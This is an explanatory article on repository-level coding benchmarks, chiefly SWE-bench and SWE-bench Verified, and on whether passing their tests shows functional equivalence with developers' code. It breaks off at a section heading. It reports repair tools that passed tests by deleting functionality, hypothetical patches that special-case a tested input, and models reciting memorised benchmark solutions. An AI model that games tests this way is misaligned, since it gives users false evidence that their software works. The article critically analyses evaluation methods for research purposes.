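# Repository-level coding benchmarks for AI agents and whether passing them shows functional equivalence with real software

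## What functional equivalence means and how a benchmark can test for it

Repository-level coding benchmarks measure how well language models handle whole software projects rather than single short functions. Each task gives the model an existing project to change or a program to build from scratch. A grading script then marks the result as a pass or a fail, usually by running tests. A pass may show only that the model's code matches the software human developers wrote on the tested inputs, though people often read it as evidence that the two do the same thing. How much these readings differ depends on what "the same thing" means and where the tested inputs come from.

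A *repository* contains all the files in a software project, including its source code, tests and build instructions. Programmers change a repository with a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. In this field, an *agent* is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a terminal and a file editor. It opens files, runs a command, edits the code based on the output and runs the command again, until it submits a patch or a finished program.

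A test is a small piece of code that runs other code on a chosen input and reports a failure if the result is wrong. Suppose a public library charges 5 dollars for any book more than 30 days overdue, and computes the charge with this function in the language Python:

```
def late_fee(days):
    fee = 0
    if days > 30:
        fee = 5
    return fee
```

A *unit test* calls a single function directly and compares the result with a value a programmer wrote beforehand. For example, it might check that `late_fee(40)` returns 5. A *behavioural test* runs the finished program as a user would and checks its output. A unit test works only if the solution contains a function with the name it calls, while a behavioural test works regardless of the programming language or how the code is organised.

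### The definition and its two open places

Two programs P and Q are *functionally equivalent* on a domain D, the set of inputs under consideration, if they give the same observable result for every input in D:

for every x in D, obs(P(x)) = obs(Q(x))

The definition does not specify D or obs, and the choice of either can change whether two programs count as equivalent. For example, a version of `late_fee` that uses `30 < days` instead of `days > 30` charges the same fee for every whole number. If D also includes text, a caller could pass in "forty". Both versions would then raise the same type of Python error, but with different messages, because the message includes the comparison sign. With text in D, the versions are equivalent only if obs ignores the wording of the message.

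Benchmarks define obs in different ways. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) compares what a program prints, its exit code (a number that tells the operating system whether the run succeeded) and its effects on files. It does not compare running time or memory, so a far slower program can still count as equivalent. GSO, a benchmark described in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026), does measure speed. Its 102 tasks come from performance improvements that experts made to open-source projects, and an agent's patch succeeds only if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. A patch that changes nothing would therefore fail GSO, even though the resulting program would be equivalent to the original by ProgramBench's standard.

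Equivalence to a *reference implementation*, the human-written program whose behaviour a benchmark takes as correct, also differs from compliance with a written specification. Say the library's printed rules impose the fee on books "30 days or more" overdue. The function above charges only from day 31, so it has a bug. If an agent works from the rules and writes `days >= 30`, its code complies with the specification but is not equivalent to the reference. To be equivalent, it would have to reproduce the bug and break the rules. Specifications also leave gaps. The rules don't cover a negative number of days, so two programs can both comply and still behave differently. If the agent receives only the rules and the grader compares its code with the reference, the tests may be *over-strict*, meaning they reject valid solutions for lacking details that were not in the task. *Weak* tests accept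 incorrect solutions.

### Why tests can only sample

No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly answer, for all programs, a question about what a program does, rather than how it is written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

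No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Given a program P that produces output and any program M, we can build a program Q that runs M to the end, discards the result, and then does exactly what P does. Q is equivalent to P if M finishes, but not if M runs forever, because Q then never produces anything. An algorithm that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore determine whether any program M finishes, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable by any algorithm.

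The theorem rules out only a universal checker. Somebody may well find a proof for a particular pair of programs, and if D is finite and every run ends, one could in principle test every input, though in practice D is nearly always too large. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need around 10^22 years to test them all.

So graders sample, and statistics gives the best case for what a sample can establish. Suppose an agent's program disagrees with the reference on a fraction p of the inputs that occur in real use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from that real use. The chance that all n agree is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

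p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For n take 770, the median number of tests per task that Yang and colleagues report. If all 770 agree, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of disagreement is below about 0.39%.

Passing all 770 tests is real but modest evidence of functional equivalence. A program that is wrong on one real input in a thousand would still pass them all 46% of the time. If the error rate were at the upper bound of 0.39%, a tool that runs a million times a day would produce 3,900 wrong results daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests.

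Benchmark tests also seldom come from such a draw. In ProgramBench, an agent wrote the tests while trying to execute as much of the reference's source code as possible, so an option that hardly anyone uses may get as many tests as one that everyone uses. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported software issues, the tests come from the files that developers edited when they fixed each issue. Tests can also overlap. Twenty checks of one feature tend to pass or fail together, so 770 tests can carry as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. If an agent can run the grading tests while it works, it can keep editing until its program passes, and the passing results are then poor evidence of how the program handles other inputs. Benchmark designers guard against this with *hidden tests*, which the agent cannot access.

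Hand-picked tests do not always make the agent look better than it is. A tester who deliberately tries day 30 and day 31 will find a fault that random borrowers might not run into for months. But when tests are chosen this way, the 0.39% figure no longer describes what a user would experience.

### Coverage and mutation score

Without a random sample, testers judge a test suite by how thoroughly it exercises the code. *Line coverage* is the share of a program's source lines that the tests execute. The test `late_fee(40)` alone gives 100% line coverage of the function, but it doesn't check a book returned on time. *Branch coverage* is finer because it measures whether each condition has come out both true and false. The test's branch coverage is 50%, and adding `late_fee(10)` raises it to 100%.

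Coverage records only that code ran, so a test that called the function and ignored its result would score just as well. The *mutation score* is the share of small faults, planted in the program one at a time, that make at least one test fail. With four planted faults, for example, a suite with full branch coverage can still miss two.

| Planted fault | `late_fee(10)`, should be 0 | `late_fee(40)`, should be 5 | Do the tests detect it? |
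|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | 5 | 0 | yes |
| `fee = 5` becomes `fee = 6` | 0 | 6 | yes |
| `>` becomes `>=` | 0 | 5 | no |
| `30` becomes `31` | 0 | 5 | no |

The mutation score is 50%. Tests at exactly 30 and 31 days would catch the two planted changes that survived. A score below 100% does not always mean the tests have a gap, because some planted changes don't affect the program's behaviour. Identifying those changes requires working out whether the original and changed programs are functionally equivalent.

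### Running the candidate beside the original

All the tests so far need someone to work out the right answer in advance. *Differential testing* avoids this by running two implementations on the same inputs and comparing the results. For example, running an agent's `late_fee` and the original on every whole number from 0 to 365 would reveal a mistaken `>=`, because the results would differ at 30.

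Fuzzing adds a program that generates inputs in bulk, usually by altering earlier ones at random. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, combined the two techniques to score how similarly pairs of Python programs behave. They ran each pair on generated inputs (2,000 for single functions, 1,000 for whole programs), repeated this five times, and averaged the share of inputs on which the outputs matched. They took the most care in defining D, because purely random inputs would produce differences that do not matter. For example, a function that expects a sorted list and its length has no defined behaviour on an unsorted list. A language model drafted the rules for valid inputs, and the researchers checked them by hand.

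The simplest repository-level equivalence test comes from *R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), a system that turns GitHub projects into test environments. R2E picks a function from a project and prompts a model to write a new version from the function's description and the surrounding code. A *harness*, a script that sets up whatever the function needs to run, then calls the new function and the original on the same inputs and compares the results. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the harnesses, which required it to invent inputs but not to predict outputs, since the original function supplies those. The researchers checked each harness by running it with the original function on both sides, and discarded it if the results differed or the script broke down. About half the harnesses passed.

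One example in Jain's thesis is `indexer`, a function from a signal-processing project that lists the recordings in a folder. The harness creates a temporary folder, fills it with small made-up files, and runs both versions on it. It then checks that the two lists have the same length and that corresponding entries agree on the recording's size and its starting position in the file. These comparisons make up all of obs, so a candidate that got some other field wrong would still pass.

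The finished benchmark has 246 tasks from 137 repositories, with functions averaging 10.5 lines and 11.5 tests. If each test tried one input, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule would still allow for disagreement on up to 22% of cases after twelve agreements out of twelve, even on random inputs. The average branch coverage of 92.2% is better evidence, although Jain calls coverage a "softer check" and recommends mutation testing as a next step. The researchers also left out functions with many peculiar corner cases, because a short description cannot specify them precisely. A dozen tests would be most misleading for those functions, so passing a dozen tests in R2E is probably stronger evidence of equivalence than passing a dozen for an arbitrary piece of code.

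A proof of equivalence would cover all of D instead of a sample. For example, the definitions of `>` and `<` imply that `days > 30` and `30 < days` agree for all whole numbers, so testing them would add nothing. For larger programs, the prover has to state D and obs in a formal language, and a computer can then check every step of the proof. The guarantee covers only what was stated, so a proof about outputs doesn't establish anything about running time.

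Formal statements of this kind are precise, but Jain says they take a lot of work to write and require specialised expertise, which explains the appeal of running many tests instead. Syzygy, a translation system in the same thesis, converted Google's compression library Zopfli from about 3,000 lines of C into Rust, and the comparison with the original covered a million inputs. If those inputs had been a random sample of real use, they would put the rate of disagreement below three in a million. A proof would establish that the two programs never disagree, even on inputs that an attacker picks because they are rare.

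### Scoring code by its text

Running tests requires a working installation of every project, which takes a lot of work to set up. Several early repository benchmarks avoided this work by comparing the model's text with the developer's. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) hides one line of a source file and tests whether the model can predict it from the lines before it and relevant snippets of other files in the project. In the hardest setting, the missing line is the first in its file to use code from elsewhere in the repository, so the model has no earlier use to copy. The test material came from 1,075 Python and 594 Java repositories that first appeared on GitHub between February and August 2023, which lowered the risk of *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's solutions in a model's training data.

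Liu and colleagues scored the predicted line in two ways. Exact match gives 1 if the line is identical to the developer's and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity gives partial credit, and *RepoCoder* (2023), a work on the same kind of task, states the formula:

ES = 1 − Lev(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|)

Here Lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn text A into text B, and the vertical bars stand for length. Suppose the developer wrote `if days > 30:`. The faulty line `if days >= 30:` is one insertion away and has 14 characters, so it scores 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. The line `if 30 < days:` is correct for every whole number, but it is eight edits away and has 13 characters, so it scores 0.38. Both lines score 0 on exact match.

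CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four scores, two of which compare the text of the programs. One is BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of consecutive words and symbols that two texts share. The other is a variant of BLEU that gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. The remaining two scores compare the grammatical structure of the programs and the way values flow from one variable to another. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which presents a family of code models, reports CodeBLEU on RepoBench alongside exact match and edit similarity.

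All these scores measure *surface similarity*, which can be high when behaviour differs and low when it is the same, as two examples from Dristi and Dwyer show. Their original function tests whether a word is a palindrome by comparing each letter with its counterpart at the other end and returning false as soon as a pair differs (`!=`). Changing that operator to `==` makes the function return false as soon as a pair matches, so it rejects "level" and accepts "ab", although its surface similarity to the original is 0.99. A third version, which simply compares the word with its reversal, has a similarity of only 0.48 but behaves identically to the original on every word.

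Dristi and Dwyer put the functional similarity of the look-alike pair at 0.00, which is slightly too low. In a word with an odd number of letters, the middle letter always matches itself, so both functions return "no" for "abc", though the altered one is right only by accident. A test suite made up of words like "abc" would not reveal any difference between them.

CodeBLEU scores have correlated much more strongly with human ratings than with functional correctness. *CodeBLEU* (2020) reports correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with ratings by human judges, not with the results of running the code. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions with tests, *CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports correlations of 0.18 to 0.50 between CodeBLEU and functional correctness, depending on the programming language and the type of correlation. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) cites a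 2021 finding that functionally different programs often get higher BLEU scores than equivalent ones. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) examined 100 functions that ChatGPT had written from descriptions with the paper's best-performing prompt, and found that only 31 were functionally equivalent to the reference.

Dristi and Dwyer isolated the cause using 1,000 pairs of programs that behave identically. A good measure of function should give every pair the same high score, but CodeBLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how alike the two texts looked. Equivalent pairs averaged 0.49 and pairs of solutions to unrelated problems averaged 0.17, which is the right order, but pairs that differed by a small planted fault averaged 0.97. Three other measures, two of which use trained language models, also scored the faulty programs above the equivalent ones.

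The planted faults are a stress test, and the programs are short and all in Python, so the size of the effect need not carry over to whole repositories. Its direction is still a concern when grading strong models, because their mistakes are more likely to be near misses. *Codev-Bench* (2024) reports a milder result for repository-level completion. Across 16 models, the correlation between average edit similarity and the share of completions that passed unit tests was 0.99 in one scenario and 0.82, 0.79 and 0.53 in the others. Average similarity over many completions can therefore rank models roughly correctly even where it misjudges single answers, but this does not justify using similarity to decide whether a particular patch is right. *RepoCoder* had already used the repositories' own unit tests for its longer tasks, on the grounds that running the code is more reliable.

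### Plausible patches and correct patches

A program can pass its tests and still be defective, a problem that researchers in automated program repair documented years before language-model agents took up the same work. Their repair tools repeatedly altered a faulty program until its test suite passed. GenProg, the best known, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches. The paper called a patch *plausible* if it produced correct outputs for all inputs in the test suite, and separately checked whether it was *correct*, meaning that it removed the defect.

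For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch was plausible. Some of the acceptance tests had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, whatever it printed. GenProg had correct patches for only 2 of the 105 defects. Of its 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. If a crash occurs in a feature that the tests barely cover, deleting the feature removes the crash. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. When they reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed its wrong patches, it produced no patches, correct or incorrect.

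*ComPass* (2026), a paper on judging patches automatically, still uses this vocabulary. It calls a plausible patch correct if it is also semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix, and *overfitting* if it is not. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) puts the overfitting rate in the 2015 study at 92% to 98% for the three tools examined, and cites later measurements of 73% to 81% on two sets of small C programs. These rates are weak evidence about today's agents, because GenProg's search was guided only by the number of passed tests, whereas an agent can read the description of the problem and the code around it.

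The distinction applies to any grader that relies on tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) applied it to language-model agents and separated two questions that the repair definition combines: whether a plausible patch behaves differently from the developers' patch, and whether that difference makes it wrong.

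## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported issues

The plausible patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu examined came from SWE-bench, which became a standard test of how well language models handle real software projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. A GitHub user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an *issue*, a public note that describes the problem. A developer who has a solution submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the project's files, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Careful developers include new tests in the pull request to check that the problem is gone. SWE-bench uses the issue as the task and those tests to grade the model's solution.

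### From a pull request to a task

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that edited at least one test file. They split each one into a test patch, containing the changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path, and a *reference patch*, containing the remaining changes. The reference patch is the developers' own solution, and many papers call it the gold patch.

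Next, the researchers took the project as it stood before the fix, added the test patch, and ran the tests with and without the reference patch. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail without the reference patch and pass with it, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times and check that existing features still work. The researchers dropped candidates that had no fail-to-pass test, that they could not install and run, or whose tests stopped with a missing-name error before the fix. Tests with this error usually call a function created in the fix, and an agent cannot know its name.

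The agent gets the text of the issue and the old version of the project, but not the reference patch or the tests. The average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. The median reference patch changes only about 15 lines in one function.

To grade a patch, a script restores the old version of the project, adds the test patch and the agent's patch, and runs the tests. The agent resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks one pass-to-pass test gets no credit. The script never compares the agent's code with the reference patch, so an agent can fix the issue differently from the developers.

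The script runs only the test files that the developers edited in the original pull request, not the project's whole test suite. Suppose the library software from the previous section keeps its tests for late fees and reservations in separate files, and the developers edited only the fee tests. A patch that corrected the fee but broke reservations would pass. Often only one test checks the new behaviour, since the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but just one fail-to-pass test.

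### One task from issue to verdict

The task sphinx-8713 comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from Python code. Its napoleon extension formats the descriptions of a function's parameters, and the setting `napoleon_use_param` changes the format. A user reported that napoleon did not format the "Other Parameters" section properly when this setting was on. The issue included the code the user suspected and an example that reproduced the error.

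The developers fixed it by copying the logic that napoleon already used for ordinary parameters. Jimenez and colleagues compared their fix with a patch from SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for this kind of task. In outline, the two patches work like this:

```
Developers' patch:
    if napoleon_use_param is on:
        use the parameter format
    otherwise:
        use the old format

Model's patch:
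    use the parameter format
```

SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its patch does not check the setting. Both patches use the parameter format when the setting is on, as in the issue, but only the developers' patch keeps the old format when it is off. The test `test_parameters_with_class_reference` generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. The model's patch failed this test, so the task counted as unresolved.

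The verdict was correct, but only because the developers had a test for a case that the issue did not mention. Without that test, the patch would have passed, making it what the program repair literature calls "plausible", yet it would have changed the documentation of projects that had deliberately turned the setting off.

### How OpenAI chose the 500 Verified tasks

OpenAI's researchers were more worried about the opposite error, tests that reject correct patches. Their *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether he was missing something. The developers decided to phase the argument out. Their test checks for the exact wording of a warning, which they settled while discussing the pull request. An agent that made `copy` work would fail, and so would one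 that phased it out with a differently worded warning.

To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers with Python experience review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers per task. They rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and, separately, on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems, and acknowledged that the rule probably threw out some good ones. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the longer ones as possible and picking the rest at random.

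OpenAI and the SWE-bench team also built a new grading system to stop faulty installations from causing test failures. It runs each task in a container, a packaged copy of the software environment. Some tasks still don't work on the computers of Epoch AI, a research group, so its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, covers only the 484 that do.

GPT-4o resolved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the increase occurred because the new set has a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

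The reviewers did not rate whether tests accept wrong solutions, although they could use a free-text box to mention tests that were easy to game. In one Verified task, the function `kernS` in SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers fixed the bug and added one check, that `kernS` gives the right result for this input. A reviewer gave the check the best possible rating because it would accept every valid solution. It would also accept a patch that treated this input as a special case and still crashed on `(3*x)/(x-1)`. Reviewers considered the Verified tasks fair to the agent, but a patch that passes one may still behave differently from the developers' patch.

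### What kinds of work the tasks cover

Most of the 500 tasks are small repairs. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that 87% are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. They estimated more than four hours for only three tasks. These estimates may be too low. When METR, which evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four tasks from the under-15-minute group, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

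The tasks also come from a narrow range of software. Nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites, and more than 80% come from just five projects. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain attribute the focus on small bugs to the selection process, because pull requests that resolve an issue and add tests tend to be small and self-contained. The 2024 review then removed issues with vague descriptions, which are common in ordinary software work.

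The repairs in SWE-bench are small. In the shortest group, the reference patch changes an average of five lines in a project that may have hundreds of thousands. Even if an agent changed nothing, its program would agree with the developers' version on almost every input. Equivalence therefore depends on whether the two versions agree on the inputs that reach the changed lines, and SWE-bench usually has only a few tests for those.

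### Scores close to the ceiling

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had each model write a patch in a single attempt rather than work as an agent. A search program selected files for the model that shared words with the issue. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the developers had edited.

Later scores depend partly on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results of its actions. GPT-4o's 33.2% came from the best open-source scaffold of the time, and Brand and Denain report 23% for it with a different one. To make models easier to compare, the SWE-bench team also runs them all in one minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

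By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. R&D World (2026), using figures from Anthropic's own reports, lists later scores of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports 96.0%, averaged over five runs. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent ranking last updated in September 2026, has Claude Opus 5 highest at 97.0%. It also lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are already so close to 100%.

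### OpenAI's audit of the tests

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February, when progress seemed to have slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen some of the tasks during training. OpenAI recommends replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

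For the audit, OpenAI ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each selected task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require particular details of the code | 35.5% | 49 |
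| Tests check features that are not in the task description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

The tests for the task pylint-4551 require a function with a particular name. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, and a user asked for the diagrams to show variables' type annotations. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. If an agent's code has no function with this name, the test file doesn't load and every test in it fails, even if the agent's code draws the same diagrams as the developers'. A behavioural test that checked only the diagrams would accept both versions. The rule against missing names should have kept this task out of SWE-bench, because the import also fails before the fix, but the task got through.

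The developers' pull request for sympy-18199 fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one. That issue concerns the function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. The function missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. OpenAI found that models often fixed this problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

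The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the tasks OpenAI did not audit may include more. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. They inspected far fewer tasks than OpenAI and had to guess the error rate among tasks that at least one system had solved.

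The audit was also a poor way to find weak tests. When a test accepts a wrong patch, the model appears to have solved the task, so an audit that starts from failures will tend to miss the weak test. Researchers have used other tools, including PatchDiff and UTBoost, to look for such patches.

OpenAI described the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. In Vals AI's run, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of these tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers thought, and a model may sometimes guess a name such as `get_annotation`. Claude Opus 5 may also have learned that name in training, since it appears in OpenAI's article and the model has training data from as late as May 2026, three months after the article came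 out.

### Contamination

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because developers published every reference patch before the benchmark existed. The patches remain in later versions of the projects, and release notes describe many of them. A model can therefore learn the answers from public code without anyone training it on the benchmark.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared older and newer tasks for signs that models were recalling solutions. Given the files that the developers had edited, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones. They found the small difference encouraging. But a model that solves fewer than one task in twenty cannot be recalling many solutions, so the result is little evidence about whether later models do.

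OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, where the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with this name in about version 4.1 or 4.2, which it could not have learned from the issue.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about all 500 tasks. GPT-5 had the description, the reference patch and the tests for each task, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. Another model rated how much the answers revealed. In the cases with the strongest evidence, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. OpenAI published one such case for each model:

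- GPT-5.2 received a task number and a phrase from an issue about Django's login code. It reproduced the developers' new condition exactly, including a check for a missing password that was not in the phrase.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that the developers had changed in a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. It also quoted the four lines of code they had removed and the comment above them.
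- Gemini 3 Flash received only the number of a Django task. It gave the details of the issue and the developers' change to the rule for valid usernames.

These examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the material. The examples don't show how much contamination raised the scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. The news site The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might also have had a strategic reason to drop the benchmark, since contamination can make rival models look better. Such a motive would not invalidate the evidence, which includes examples from one of OpenAI's own models.

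Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorisation on Claude Mythos Preview's scores by removing tasks the model might have memorised and recalculating. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of that analysis, reports some signs of memorisation, but the model kept a substantial lead over other models however strictly Anthropic filtered the tasks. This is good evidence that memorisation did not produce the whole lead, though such a filter can miss cases where the model remembers the idea of a fix but writes the code differently.

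### What a recalled patch shows

The Django username task shows why a patch can be correct and still reveal little about a model's ability. Django accepted usernames that ended with a line break, because the `$` in its pattern for valid names also matches just before a final line break. The developers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. A model that remembers this fix can write the same patch as a programmer who works it out. The two patched versions of Django then accept and reject the same usernames, including those that nobody tested.

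Contamination therefore does not make a recalled patch less equivalent to the developers' patch. If the model copies that patch in full, the two are certain to be equivalent, which no set of passing tests could establish. But contamination does make a pass a less reliable predictor of success on other tasks. A programmer who understood the problem could probably fix a similar one in a company's private code, but a model that only remembered Django's solution might not.

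A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recalls the solutions to a share r of the tasks and passes all of those, and it solves a share s of the rest through its own work. Its score is then

score = r + (1 − r) × s

A model that recalls half the solutions and solves 92% of the other tasks would score 96%, and so would one that recalls 90% of the solutions and solves only 60% of the other tasks. The two would perform very differently on new software, but they can't be distinguished by this score alone.

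Remembering the original fix helps a model most when the tests are too strict. A model that remembers the name `edit_only` from Django's fix can pass a test that would reject a correct solution from someone who had never seen that fix, so a contaminated model can score higher on such tasks than a better programmer.

### How many submissions copied the developers' patch

If models passed mainly by reciting the reference patches, their submissions should often contain the same text. In November 2025, a member of the SWE-bench team wrote a script to check this for submissions on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The script removes comments from the reference and submitted patches, then checks whether the submitted patch contains every block of the developers' changes word for word. It ignores changes to any other files, so a matching submission could still behave differently because of an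 edit there.

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of the patches in a submission matched, or about 34 out of 500. No submission had more than 13% except the one from a system called Honeycomb, which had 78.7%. Its file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500, and most of the extra ones were probably reference patches included by mistake. Of the 500 that counted towards its score, only 16 matched, or 3.2%.

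A model could match a fix without having memorised it, because many fixes are only a few lines long. Two people who found the username bug independently might well both write `\Z`. Contamination is also possible when the match rate is low, since a model could remember the name of a parameter or the general idea of a solution and write the rest itself. The check also predates the models that scored above 90% in 2026.

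It does show that literal copies explain only a small part of the scores from that period. If a submission resolved 350 of the 500 tasks and had the average of 34 matches, at least 316 of its passing patches would differ in text from the developers' patches. Only running the code could show whether they also differed in behaviour.

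## Do passing SWE-bench patches behave like the developers' patches?

In a study for the 2026 software engineering conference ICSE, Wang and colleagues ran passing patches side by side with the developers' own. They used all 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from Learn-by-interact and 265 from OpenHands. The systems scored between 53% and 62%, far below the best scores of 2026.

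### Running the tests that SWE-bench leaves out

The researchers first ran every test file in each project, not only the edited ones that SWE-bench uses. They looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. To exclude *flaky* tests, which pass or fail at random, they ran these tests 20 more times with the reference patch. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for spaces at the end of a line.

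Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one of the developers' tests. Counting them as failures would lower the three scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points. One of the 68 was CodeStory's patch for django-13279, an issue that asked Django to store login sessions in an older format when a certain setting is on. The patch passed the tests that SWE-bench runs but failed another of the developers' tests, which checks the function that reads the older format. Apparently, that function could not decode what the patched code had written.

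This is the study's best-supported result, since the developers wrote the tests and their own patch passes them. The problem is also the easiest to fix, because a benchmark can run more of the tests it already has.

### How PatchDiff searches for a difference

Even a full test suite checks only what its writers thought to test. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool that compares two copies of a project, one with the agent's patch and one with the reference patch. Most functions in a large project behave the same in both copies, so much of the method involves choosing which functions to test.

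1. **Skip copies.** PatchDiff sets aside any patch that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
2. **Trace calls.** It runs the project's tests on both copies and records each chain of function calls that leads from a test to a function changed by either patch. The first function in the chain that is not part of the tests becomes a *target function*. The developers call it directly in their tests, so they usually have definite expectations about what it should do.
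3. **Choose targets.** It keeps at most ten target functions, preferring those with the shortest chains, because a model can more easily work out how the change affects them.
4. **Extract context.** It collects the code of the target and of the other functions in its chains, as they stood before the fix, and removes unrelated functions from those files.
5. **Write tests.** GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, receives both patches, the context and an example chain from each copy. It reasons about how the patches differ and then writes tests that should pass under one patch and fail under the other. PatchDiff requests ten answers per target.
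6. **Repair tests.** If an answer does not separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model sees the results from the reference copy and corrects the tests to pass there. It gets two rounds of repair.
7. **Filter tests.** PatchDiff discards tests that enter the project through a function other than the target. It runs the rest 20 times under each patch, and keeps a test if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

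The last condition is rather lenient, since one random failure in 20 runs would satisfy it. The researchers also tried two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose projects used a recent enough version of Python. Neither found a difference for any patch, while PatchDiff found one for 56. But Pynguin crashed on most projects and CoverUp often failed to set them up, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well their tests would have done had they run.

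### sympy-22714: a fix that switches off a check

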